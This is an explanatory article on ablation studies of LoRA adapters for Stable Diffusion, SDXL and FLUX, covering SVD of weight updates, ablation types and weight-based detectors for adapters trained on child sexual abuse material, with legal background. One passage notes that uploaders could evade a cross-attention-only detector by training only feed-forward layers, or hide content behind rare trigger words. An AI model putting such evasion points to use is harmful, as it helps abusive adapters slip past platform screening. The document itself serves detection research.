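# Ablation studies of diffusion-model weights: finding which components carry a safety-relevant concept

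## Diffusion models, LoRA adapters and the problem of screening them

An ablation study removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Researchers run such studies on text-to-image diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX, to find out which of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) carry information about a particular subject. Anyone can download and modify the weights of these models. People who want a model to draw something new rarely retrain all of it. Instead, they train a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that loads on top of the original model (the base model), and then share the file. Many adapters teach a drawing style or a fictional character, but some teach the model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or sexual images of real people, and platforms that host adapters have to find these. An adapter's weights hold a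 good deal of evidence about its training images, and ablations help show where in the file that evidence is.

### How noise becomes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, the developers take an image, mix random noise into it and adjust a neural network until it predicts well which noise they added. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, write the mixing step as

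x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks from almost 1 towards 0 as the timestep t goes up. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, for example, the network receives the image at half strength with noise at 0.87 strength on top. The training loss is the squared distance between the real noise and the predicted noise. Making a new picture means running the process backwards: start from pure noise, predict the noise in it, take some of that away, and repeat for a few dozen steps until an image remains.

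Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed copy of the image, a design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder compresses each image into a small grid called a latent, the denoising runs entirely on latents, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass. For a 512 by 512 image, the latent is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, 48 times fewer numbers than in the pixels. No picture exists until the decoder runs, so a researcher screening a model can run the denoising steps on random noise, record the activity inside the network and stop there. Gaussian probing, the method of Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), works this way.

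The prompt steers the process at every step. The software usually makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

### The parts an adapter can change

A text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) into a vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then go to the denoising network, which in Stable Diffusion and SDXL is a U-Net. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts Stable Diffusion's text encoder at about 123 million parameters and its U-Net at about 860 million.

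The encoder half of the U-Net shrinks the latent grid in stages from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8, while the vector at each grid point grows from 320 numbers to 1,280. The mid-block works on the 8 by 8 grid. The decoder half then enlarges the grid again, and shortcut connections carry copies of the encoder's features to it so that it does not have to rebuild fine detail from the coarse grid. The text encoder and the autoencoder are separate networks from the U-Net. In ablation papers, "encoder" and "decoder" on their own usually mean the two halves of the U-Net.

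Each stage contains residual blocks, built from convolutions, and most stages also contain attention blocks. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the network takes in the timestep through the residual blocks and the prompt through cross-attention.

Cross-attention works as follows. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies the local image features by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies every token's text vector by a matrix W_K to get a key, and by a matrix W_V to get a value. The closer the match between a position's query and a token's key, the more weight that token gets at that position. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

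Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the width of the keys, and the softmax turns raw match scores into weights that sum to one. Roughly, the key projection helps determine where in the image a word has an effect, and the value projection determines what the word contributes there. A fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the result back to the image features.

Self-attention uses the same arithmetic, except that the queries, keys and values all come from the image features. It lets the model keep distant parts of a picture consistent, so that a face has two matching eyes. The feed-forward layers come after the attention layers and transform each position separately. An adapter can change any of these matrices, and the types its maker chooses to change are called its target modules.

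The layout differs between base models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention blocks: six in the encoder, one in the mid-block and nine in the decoder. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) gives this count and describes a detector, built at the UK AI Security Institute, that uses the updates to those blocks. SDXL has a second text encoder and a U-Net three times larger, mostly because of added attention blocks (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). FLUX is a diffusion transformer, a long stack of attention and feed-forward blocks at one resolution. It has no U-Net encoder, mid-block or decoder, so a finding about the mid-block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has no direct counterpart in FLUX. In its 19 "double-stream" blocks, text and image positions have separate weights but attend to one another in a single joint operation, which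 also makes the distinction between cross-attention and self-attention less clear.

### What a LoRA adapter stores

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. The method comes from work on language models, and *LoRA* (2021) sets out the version that image-model users later took over. Take one weight matrix W0 in the base model, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning would change every entry. LoRA freezes W0 and adds an update

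ΔW = BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the adapted layer computes W0x + BAx. Training changes only A and B. It begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that ΔW is zero at the start and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until the first training step.

LoRA stores far fewer numbers than the full matrix contains. For example, a value projection deep in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns 768-number text vectors into 1,280-number image features, so the full matrix has 1,280 × 768 = 983,040 entries. At rank 16, the most common rank in a survey of public adapters by Africa and colleagues, B has 1,280 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 768. Together they have 16 × (1,280 + 768) = 32,768 entries, one thirtieth of the original. Similar reductions across all the adapted matrices make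 the file easy to post and to swap in and out. The reduction was larger in the original language-model setting, where *LoRA* reports that a GPT-3 checkpoint shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The software also multiplies the update by α/r, where α is a constant that the adapter's maker picks. With r = 16, an α of 16 applies the update at full strength and an α of 8 applies it at half strength. Two adapters can thus contain the same learned change at different strengths, so anyone who compares adapters by the size of their weights has to account for α/r.

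Analysing the factors A and B separately can also mislead, because many different pairs give the same product BA and therefore the same model behaviour. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes the file but leaves BA unchanged, so it makes more sense to analyse the product.

### Splitting an update into directions

The standard tool for that is singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

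ΔW = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + σ3 u3 v3ᵀ + …

Each piece has a strength σ (the singular value), an output direction u and an input direction v. The directions all have length one, and the u's are perpendicular to each other, as are the v's. By convention, the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. A rank-16 update has at most 16 pieces, however large the matrix is.

Each piece measures how far an input points along v, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds the result to the output along u. In the value projection above, v1 is a direction in the 768-dimensional space of text vectors and u1 is a direction in the 1,280-dimensional space of image features. If σ1 is 5 and σ2 is 1, an input that points equally along v1 and v2 produces a change five times as large along u1 as along u2. Qiu and colleagues point out that the update adds nothing to the output when the input is perpendicular to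 all the v's. In our rank-16 example, the adapter therefore changes nothing at this layer in at least 752 of the 768 input dimensions.

The decomposition removes the ambiguity between B and A, except that flipping the signs of u1 and v1 together leaves their piece unchanged. Software that compares adapters therefore has to choose a sign first. The scale α/r changes only the strengths. The decomposition makes it possible to separate the size of a change from its direction, and to delete one piece of an update without changing the others.

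### Why read the weights at all

To screen adapters, hosting platforms rely mainly on the descriptions, tags, trigger words and sample images that uploaders provide, and an uploader can use these to hide what an adapter does. Qiu and colleagues cite a study of 221,304 model assets on CivitAI, a large hosting site, that flagged about 15% of them as targeting real individuals. An adapter shared privately may have no description at all.

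Another way to screen an adapter is to generate images with it and inspect them. This works badly even where it is legal, because the tester has to guess which prompts will bring out the hidden subject, and an adapter can be set up to respond only to a rare trigger word. Suriyakumar and colleagues also point to the psychological burden on the people who inspect the images and to the number of adapters, with CivitAI reporting hundreds of thousands of newly trained LoRAs in a single month.

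Testing a model by trying to generate the material is not a lawful option for CSAM in many places. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that in the United States and several other jurisdictions, the attempt is unlawful regardless of the tester's intent or success. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a proposal from Stanford researchers for a safe harbour that would let US companies test their models without fear of prosecution. In Britain, Hanson (2025), writing as a minister in November 2025, said in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were either legally blocked from testing whether a model can produce CSAM or ran a significant legal risk if they tried. Meanwhile, reports of AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse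 for such reports, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

British law is moving to cover adapters as well as images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" made for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition of "thing" includes information in electronic form, which on its face covers a file of LoRA weights. A service that unknowingly stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it knows, so a platform that found one through reliable screening would have to remove it promptly to keep this protection. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that only certain provisions took effect that June, and the image-generator offence was still not in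 force in July.

The same Act will let ministers permit relevant organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as measuring what they can do, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* expects a small number of authorised bodies to work under strict conditions. This may help the researchers who get permission, but it does little for a platform that receives thousands of files a day. Most academics will still be limited to studying benign proxies, which are harmless stand-ins such as the apparent age of faces.

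### Scoring a detector

To test whether weights reveal a subject, researchers train many adapters on known subjects, convert each adapter's weights into a list of numbers and fit a classifier that predicts the subject from those numbers. They usually report the classifier's success as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. For example, 20 adapters trained on children's faces and 30 trained on adults' faces form 600 child-adult pairs, and a classifier that ranks 570 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.95. Random guessing gives 0.5. When there are more than two subjects, researchers often score each subject against all the others and average the results (the "macro one-vs-rest" AUROC). Random guessing still gives 0.5 on this measure however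 many subjects there are, but its accuracy is one in three with three equally common subjects and one in seven with seven.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false flags to be usable. If 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful, a detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 1,094 flags, of which 999 are false. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore report precision (the share of flags that are right) and the false positive rate alongside AUROC.

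A detector can also memorise its training examples. The one built by Africa and colleagues takes in 12,480 numbers per adapter and had 957 adapters to learn from in its main benchmark, so a classifier could fit its training examples perfectly from their quirks alone. Cross-validation guards against this. In the five-fold version, the researchers split the adapters into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set. They normally keep the mix of subjects equal across the groups. If adapters from one image collection land on both sides of the split, the classifier can still learn to recognise the collection, so holding out whole datasets is a stricter test.

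### The question an ablation asks

"Safety-relevant" needs a definition before anyone can look for the signal. Suriyakumar and colleagues count an adapter as safety-relevant if its maker trained it directly on images from the harmful category. This narrow definition excludes merged models and adapters that become dangerous only in combination with another adapter. Its advantage is that direct training on harmful images might leave a trace in the weights.

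A classifier might label adapters correctly by detecting traces of the training recipe, such as the rank or learning rate, or the style of one particular image collection. The safety-relevant signal is the part that depends on the content and persists when the recipe and dataset change. Most experiments use benign content as a proxy, and their results may not carry over to harmful content.

An ablation then tests how much of that signal is lost when a component is removed. The component might be a region of the U-Net, a type of target module or a single singular direction. Suppose a classifier separates child-face from adult-face adapters at an AUROC of 0.99 using the updates to all 16 cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers then withhold some of the updates and retrain the classifier. If it still scores 0.99 without the mid-block's update, that update wasn't needed for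 the score. If it drops to 0.5 without the nine decoder updates, the updates to the other seven blocks contained nothing this classifier could use.

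## Three ways to remove a component: from the classifier's input, from the running model, and from training

A readout ablation withholds some of an adapter's updates from a classifier. The image model never runs, so the test can show where a concept is readable in the weights, but not whether the model relies on those weights. A functional ablation switches off part of an adapter while the model generates images. A training restriction limits which weights new adapters can change. Papers call all three methods ablations, but the methods can give different results for the same component.

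| | Readout ablation | Functional ablation | Training restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers remove | Numbers from the classifier's input | Part of the update in the running model | The freedom to change some weights in training |
| What takes its place | Nothing, a constant or random numbers | Usually the base model's own weights | The base model's own weights, from the first training step |
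| What they measure | AUROC across many adapters | Change in activations or images | Whether the new adapter learns the concept |
| Question | Where can someone read the concept? | What does the model's output depend on? | Where can training store the concept? |

### Removing a component from the classifier's input

A readout ablation repeats the usual test of a detector while withholding different parts of the adapters from the classifier. Researchers fit and score a classifier on one set of components, then do the same with another set, using the same folds and classifier settings. Africa and colleagues ran this kind of test on U-Net regions, module types and singular directions.

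AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones, so the score describes the whole collection of adapters and can't locate the concept within a single uploaded file. The score also depends on the classifier, and a low score only rules out signals that the chosen classifier can use. For example, adapters trained on one subject might have a high value in both of two blocks or in neither, while adapters trained on another subject have a high value in exactly one. Logistic regression adds up the evidence from each block separately and would do no better than chance, whereas a random forest could pick up the pattern.

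Researchers also have to decide whether to fit a new classifier each time they remove a component. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. Some fit a separate model for every selection of features. Others fit one model and fill the gaps with zeros or with values from other examples. For adapters, separate classifiers suit the question better. If the encoder and the decoder both identify the subject, a classifier fitted to both may rely mostly on the decoder. Its score would then fall sharply when researchers blank out the decoder, even though a new classifier might do just as well with the encoder alone.

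### Removing a component from the running model

For a functional ablation, it helps to write the adapted model with a gate on each component:

W = W0 + Σ g_i ΔW_i

W denotes all the weights of the adapted model, and W0 those of the base model. ΔW_i is component i's part of the update, with the scale α/r already included. A component could be every change in the mid-block, every change to a feed-forward matrix, or a single term σ_i u_i v_iᵀ of a singular value decomposition. The gate g_i is 1 when component i is on and 0 when it is off, so setting every gate to 1 gives the full adapted model and setting every gate to 0 gives exactly the base model.

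*Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with one gate per layer. Common image software has such gates too. The Diffusers library's guide to adapters, *LoRA*, describes a scale setting at which 0 uses only the base weights and 1 applies the adapter fully. Hugging Face's *unet_loader_utils.py* handles separate scales for different blocks of the U-Net. A gate can also take values between 0 and 1, or change during generation. In one of the guide's examples, an adapter for a character starts at a high scale and drops to 0.2 after 20 denoising steps. A researcher could use the same feature to find out when during denoising a component matters.

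Researchers fix the prompt, the starting noise and the number of steps, then generate images with every gate open, with one gate closed, and with every gate closed, which leaves only the base model. Suppose an adapter's character appears in 90% of images with the whole adapter, in 30% with only the feed-forward gate closed, and in 10% with the base model. Closing that gate has removed 60 of the 80 percentage points that the adapter added, or 75% of its effect. The comparison with the base model matters because the base model may already encode something about the subject. For instance, Stable Diffusion can draw children's faces without any adapter, and closing an adapter's gates does not remove that ability.

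Researchers can also compare activations before any image exists, as in Gaussian probing, but then they have to account for the order of computation. The decoder half of the U-Net runs after the mid-block, so closing a decoder gate doesn't change the mid-block's activations during the first denoising step. Those activations can differ only from the second step on, once the altered noise prediction has changed the latent.

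The same approach works on language models. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) zeroed one component of an adapter at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities differed from those with the adapter intact.

Closing a gate gives researchers a natural reference point, because it restores weights that the base model's developers trained to work together. Pruning a base model offers no such reference point. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's activation, and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the resulting damage into deletion and "spoofing". In deletion, the later layers lose information they needed. In spoofing, the replacement value misleads the later layers, either because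 it resembles the value for a different input or because it conflicts with everything else they receive. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replaced each component with the constant that did the least damage. In a test on the language model GPT-2-small, this constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, which means that most of the damage from zeroing it was spoofing.

Closing one gate of an adapter does not fully avoid the problem, because training adjusted all the adapter's components together and the remaining ones were not trained to work without the missing one. For example, the mid-block update might make some features too strong, and the decoder update might compensate by weakening them. With the mid-block update removed, the decoder update still weakens those features, and the image can get worse even if the decoder holds everything the model needs to draw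 the subject.

Zhuang and colleagues trained some adapters in the ordinary way and others with gates that closed at random during the first three quarters of training. They then removed the updates to the first four, middle four, last four or alternate layers of a texture classifier. The ordinary adapters performed worse in every case. This is evidence that the damage from removing a layer depends partly on how the neighbouring layers were trained, as well as on what the layer stores. Researchers could train their own adapters with random gates to get cleaner measurements, but the results might not apply to the ordinary adapters that people upload. A simpler precaution is to generate images of unrelated subjects as well. If closing a gate spoils those too, some of the damage is general disruption.

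### Removing a component from training

In a training restriction, researchers choose the target modules before training and freeze all other weights at their base values. This takes a small change to the training script. Hugging Face's script for text-to-image models, for example, sets the rank, α and the modules that receive LoRA weights in a configuration object. The researchers then train one adapter per restriction on the same images and test whether each adapter has learned the concept. Zhuang and colleagues did this with the attention, projection and gating modules of a language model.

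A fair comparison also needs similar numbers of trainable weights. A rank-16 update to a value projection deep in the U-Net has 32,768 trainable weights, while one to a feed-forward matrix of 1,280 by 5,120 has 16 × (1,280 + 5,120) = 102,400. The feed-forward adapter might do better simply because it has about three times as many trainable weights. Raising the rank of the value projection's update to 50 would make the counts equal.

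If an adapter limited to cross-attention learns a face well, this shows that cross-attention can store the face, but not that ordinary adapters store it there. A concept that would otherwise have ended up mostly in the feed-forward layers may go into cross-attention when those are the only weights being trained. If the adapter fails to learn the face, the result is hard to interpret until the researchers have tried other ranks, learning rates and training lengths.

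Experiments that restrict training to certain modules matter for screening because uploaders choose which modules to train. If each type of module can hold a harmful concept by itself, an uploader can avoid a detector that reads only cross-attention weights by training only the feed-forward layers.

Some experiments combine a restriction with a functional ablation. In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained adapters only in FLUX's 38 single-stream blocks, which come after the double-stream blocks and process text and image together. They then loaded the updates for some of those blocks without the rest, to see whether a picture's content would separate from its style. Because the adapters could learn only within those blocks, the result may not hold for an adapter that was free to change the whole of FLUX.

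### What to put in the gap

The simplest way to do a readout ablation is to delete the withheld numbers and fit a new classifier. Setting them to zero for every adapter usually has the same effect, since a number that never varies can't help the classifier tell adapters apart.

Zeros are riskier if the researchers keep the old classifier. The singular vectors u1 have length one, so no real adapter could produce a block of zeros, and the classifier may respond to it oddly. A block from another adapter looks more realistic, but it carries evidence of that adapter's subject, which can again spoof the classifier. If a child-face adapter is given an adult-face adapter's decoder features, the classifier might label it "adult" because of the new evidence, even if its own remaining features still indicate a child.

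Deleting components also shortens the classifier's input. The detector of Africa and colleagues reads one u1 vector from the value projection of each cross-attention block. Given the block widths in Stable Diffusion 1.5, its input has 12,480 numbers, of which 4,480 come from the encoder, 1,280 from the mid-block and 6,720 from the decoder. The decoder alone therefore provides more than five times as many numbers as the mid-block alone, which may partly explain a higher score for the decoder. It would be fairer to compare the mid-block with a single decoder block that also provides 1,280 numbers.

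When researchers remove a component from the classifier's input, they can keep the input the same length by putting random vectors of the same dimension in its place, drawn afresh for each adapter, and then refitting the classifier. Suppose the classifier scores 0.98 with every component, 0.97 with one deleted, and 0.95 with that one replaced by random vectors. A detector built without the component would score 0.97. The drop from 0.98 to 0.95 shows how much more the component helps than the same quantity of random numbers, which give the classifier just as many chances to overfit.

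Random replacement has a different effect in the running model. A researcher can keep the singular values of an update and replace its directions with random ones, which gives a change of the same rank and size with no learned content. Using this in place of the real update removes the learned change and adds a disturbance, so the result mixes the two effects. The random update is more useful as a control, added to the complete adapter. If it has little effect there, but closing a gate that removes an equally large update makes the subject disappear from most images, the size of the change is unlikely to be the reason. The loss of the subject then probably has to do with what the component had learned.

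Tests that keep only a few components also need a random control. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a search that found sets of eight components, out of 46,080, that were enough to reproduce a language model's next word. On the 115 predictions used for comparison, eight components drawn at random never succeeded, and the eight with the highest individual contributions succeeded 7% of the time.

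Researchers can also take the replacement from a closely matched case. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this for language models. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", it suggests inserting activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the sentence structure. Similarly, a researcher could replace the mid-block update in a child-face adapter with the one from an adult-face adapter trained the same way. Zeroing the update would remove whatever it contributes to drawing faces in general, whereas the swap would mainly change the part related to age.

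### Leaving one out and keeping only one

In both the running model and the classifier, researchers can remove one component and keep the rest, or keep one and remove the rest. Let v(S) be the score when only the components in the set S are present. For a component i, the first method compares v(all) with v(all except i), and the second compares v(i) with v(none). The baseline v(none) is 0.5 for AUROC and the base model's score for images.

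These comparisons correspond roughly to necessity and sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both terms for a model's input features. A set of features is sufficient if keeping it preserves the original prediction to within a chosen tolerance. It is necessary if removing it returns the prediction to the baseline, again within a tolerance. If a classifier's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.85 without the decoder, the decoder clearly contributes something, but it is not necessary by this strict standard because 0.85 is still far above chance.

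Which comparison matters more depends on the purpose. Someone building a small, fast detector needs to know which component is sufficient for reading the concept, while someone trying to disable a harmful adapter by deleting part of it needs to know which components are necessary for generating the concept. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other.

Leave-one-out tests can badly understate the importance of a component that has backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect of disabling one, so only about 30% was visible. If 16 cross-attention blocks in an adapter all carried the same subject, removing any one of them could have almost no effect, which would wrongly suggest that the subject was nowhere in cross-attention.

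Both comparisons also apply only to the cases tested. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that when a prediction survives deleting part of an input, this guarantees nothing about any other input. Similarly, a component that seems dispensable on ordinary prompts may be the one that responds to a hidden trigger word.

### A worked example with two modules

Suppose that an adapter changes only cross-attention (A) and the feed-forward layers (B). The score is 1 if the model draws the subject fully, 0 if it doesn't draw it at all and ½ if the likeness is partial. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which components can combine, which they call OR, AND and ADDER gates. (These are patterns of dependence, unrelated to the gates g_i.) For the two modules, they look like this:

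| Components present | OR: either suffices | AND: both needed | ADDER: effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B only | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either module suffices, keeping only one preserves everything, but leaving one out changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only the leave-one-out test would conclude that neither module matters. If the model needs both, leaving one out destroys the subject, but keeping only one preserves nothing, so a researcher who ran only the keep-one test would reach the same conclusion.

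A single score for each module does not solve this. The usual candidate is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes the calculation as adding the components one by one in a random order, noting how much the score rises when each one joins, and averaging over all orders. Two modules have only two orders, and module A's value is ½ in all three cases. In the OR case, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if second. In the AND case, it adds 0 if first and 1 if second. In the ADDER case, it adds ½ either way. Module B gets the same values by symmetry.

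*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains why this happens. With two components, the Shapley value of each is its unique contribution plus half of what they share (redundancy) and half of what they achieve only together (synergy). The OR case has only redundancy and the AND case has only synergy. Both amounts equal 1, so each component's Shapley value is ½ in either case. A researcher can tell the cases apart by computing v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which is −1 for OR, 1 for AND and 0 for ADDER. This calculation needs all four rows of the table.

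The same two modules can also both be necessary in one kind of ablation while either is sufficient in another. For example, cross-attention might respond to the trigger word while the feed-forward layers draw the face. The model would need both to produce the picture, so deleting either one would disable the adapter, but a classifier might still recognise the subject from the module that was left.

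A full table quickly becomes too large to compute. The 16 cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 65,536 possible combinations, so generating 100 images for each would take over 6.5 million images. *ShapLoRA* (2026), which treats each rank of an adapter as a separate player, describes the exact Shapley calculation as extremely time-consuming. Zhuang and colleagues instead estimate Shapley values from random subsets of layers, but even perfect estimates would mix redundancy with synergy.

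Chen and colleagues combine two tests that require less computation. They break components one at a time in a working model and restore them one at a time in a broken one. For 16 blocks, this takes 34 settings: 16 that each leave out one block, 16 that each keep only one, the full adapter, and the base model. This is enough to recognise simple cases of OR and AND, but it can miss patterns in between. Suppose the model needs any five of the 16 blocks to draw the subject. Leaving one out would change nothing, and keeping only one would preserve nothing, so no block would appear to matter in either test. Researchers would have to try subsets of intermediate size to find the pattern.

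## Singular directions: which part of an update identifies the training subject

An adapter file stores an update as the columns of B and the rows of A, and the effect of deleting a column and its matching row depends on how the file factors the update. A rank-2 update is the sum b1a1ᵀ + b2a2ᵀ, where b1 and b2 are the columns of B, and a1ᵀ and a2ᵀ are the rows of A. Another file could store b1 and b1 + b2 as its columns, and a1ᵀ − a2ᵀ and a2ᵀ as its rows. Multiplying these out gives the same update, so the two files produce identical images. But deleting the first column and the first row leaves b2a2ᵀ in the first file and (b1 + b2)a2ᵀ in the second.

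This happens at every rank. For any invertible r by r matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged, because G and G⁻¹ cancel.

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for reading weights. They trained 10,177 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on photos of one celebrity, and tried to predict 40 attributes, such as grey hair or wearing a hat, from the weights alone. Three ordinary neural networks given the raw entries of B and A had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.52 and 0.61. A network that first converted each update into singular values and directions scored 0.90. Without the conversion step, its score fell almost to the level of the other three. The raw entries contain the same information, since multiplying B by A gives the update, but the ordinary networks extracted little of it.

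### Computing the directions

Singular value decomposition avoids this problem. Decomposing the full matrix is slow, but Han and colleagues describe an exact shortcut that works from the two thin factors:

1. Write B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular and have length one, and R_B is a small r by r matrix. This is a QR decomposition. Do the same for the transpose of A, which gives Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
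2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is also r by r.
3. Decompose M as Û Σ V̂ᵀ. The entries of Σ are the singular values of the full update.
4. Multiply Q_B by Û to get the output directions, and Q_A by V̂ to get the input directions.

The shortcut works because ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, and multiplying by Q_B or Q_A places a direction in a larger space without changing its length. For a rank-16 update to a deep value projection, the matrix to decompose shrinks from 1,280 by 768 to 16 by 16. In the researchers' timings, the shortcut took 0.78 milliseconds per update, compared with 73 milliseconds for the direct method.

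The first of two remaining ambiguities is the sign, since software can flip the signs of u1 and v1 together. If it returned u1 for half of the child-face adapters and −u1 for the other half, the vectors would average to roughly zero and a linear classifier would have little to learn from. Africa and colleagues therefore align the signs in each cross-validation fold. The matrix u1u1ᵀ is the same for both signs and would avoid the issue, but it has 1.6 million entries for a 1,280-dimensional direction.

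The second ambiguity, which is harder to fix, arises when two pieces are almost equally strong. Suppose a two-by-two update has strength 1 along the horizontal axis and 0.98 along the vertical axis, and a small disturbance adds 0.01 to each off-diagonal entry. The leading direction turns by 22.5 degrees. If the second strength is 0.2, the same disturbance turns the leading direction by only 0.7 degrees. If the two strengths are exactly equal, there is no unique leading direction. An adapter's u1 is therefore trustworthy only if its first piece is clearly stronger than its second.

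### Why the output direction might reveal the subject

To explain why their detector reads u1, Africa and colleagues use a simplified model of what an adapter learns:

ΔW = γwaᵀ

For an input x, this update adds γ(aᵀx)w to the layer's output. The vector a is a cue in the input, such as the pattern a trigger word produces. The vector w is the direction the adapter adds to the output when the cue is present, and γ sets the strength.

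If w = (3, 4), a = (1, 2, 2) and γ = 2, the update has the rows (6, 12, 12) and (8, 16, 16). Since w has length 5 and a has length 3, the only non-zero singular value is 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and u1 is w scaled to length one, or (0.6, 0.8). Halving γ reduces the singular value to 15 but doesn't affect u1. Changing the cue a to (2, −1, −1) changes v1 and the singular value, but not u1. If w depends on the subject, u1 recovers the subject-dependent direction of w whatever the adapter's strength and trigger word.

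A similar argument suggests why training might produce an update of this form. Each step of ordinary gradient descent on a full matrix adds a small matrix, the outer product of an error signal at the layer's output and the layer's input. If every training image shows the same subject, the error signals may share a common direction w, with some variation between images. The shared parts add up to w times a weighted sum of the inputs, which is the rank-one model, and the variation adds up to a remainder E.

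How much can E move u1? A version of Wedin's theorem, a standard result on singular vectors, gives a limit. Let g be the gap between the first and second singular values of the clean matrix, and let ε be the most by which E can stretch any input of length one. If ε is smaller than g, the angle θ between the old and new u1 satisfies

sin θ ≤ ε / (g − ε)

In the example with w = (3, 4), the gap is 30, so a disturbance with ε = 3 can make sin θ at most 3/27 = 0.11, an angle of about six degrees. For the two-by-two update with strengths 1 and 0.2, the limit is 0.01/0.79 = 0.0127, close to the actual value of 0.0125. With strengths 1 and 0.98, the limit is 1, which doesn't restrict the angle because sin θ can never exceed 1.

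The practical results are consistent with this. Africa and colleagues added random noise to age adapters and tested them with a detector trained on clean adapters. Noise as large as the weights lowered the detector's AUROC only from 0.992 to 0.985, and noise twice as large lowered it to 0.971. In a separate test, rounding the weights to four bits gave 0.990. Noise may have so little effect partly because it spreads over hundreds of directions. On a 1,280 by 768 matrix, random noise with the same total size as a rank-one update stretches any single direction by at most about 6% as much as the update stretches its one direction.

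Real adapters are not close to rank one, though. Qiu and colleagues report a measure of concentration, Σσ⁴ / (Σσ²)², which equals 1 for a rank-one update and falls as more pieces share the strength. It averaged 0.127 across the updates in the rank-128 adapters they trained on people's identities, so the strongest piece held on average at most 36% (the square root of 0.127) of an update's total squared strength. The adapters in the u1 benchmark have ranks of only 8 to 32 and may be more concentrated, but the model is still a big simplification for them.

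Some evidence from language models supports a single output direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that a LoRA layer added at 20 tokens of a training example with those it added at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage, and found that nearly all of them lay along one line. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured 18 language models and found that LoRA adds nearly the same vector for every input at almost every adapted matrix. On average, the shared part accounted for 89% of the squared length of what the adapter added.

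These findings fit the model's w, the vector an adapter adds, better than its a, the cue for adding it. If an adapter adds the same vector whatever the input, its cue isn't very selective. The findings could also occur without a rank-one update, because a layer whose inputs are all similar will give similar outputs under almost any update.

### The 957-adapter benchmark

To test u1 in practice, Africa and colleagues trained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on one benign subject. Of these, 300 were trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, 300 on genera from the iNaturalist wildlife collection, 100 each on birds, scenes and objects, 47 on textures and 10 on types of land cover. The researchers randomised each adapter's rank, learning rate and optimiser so that these would not correlate with the subject.

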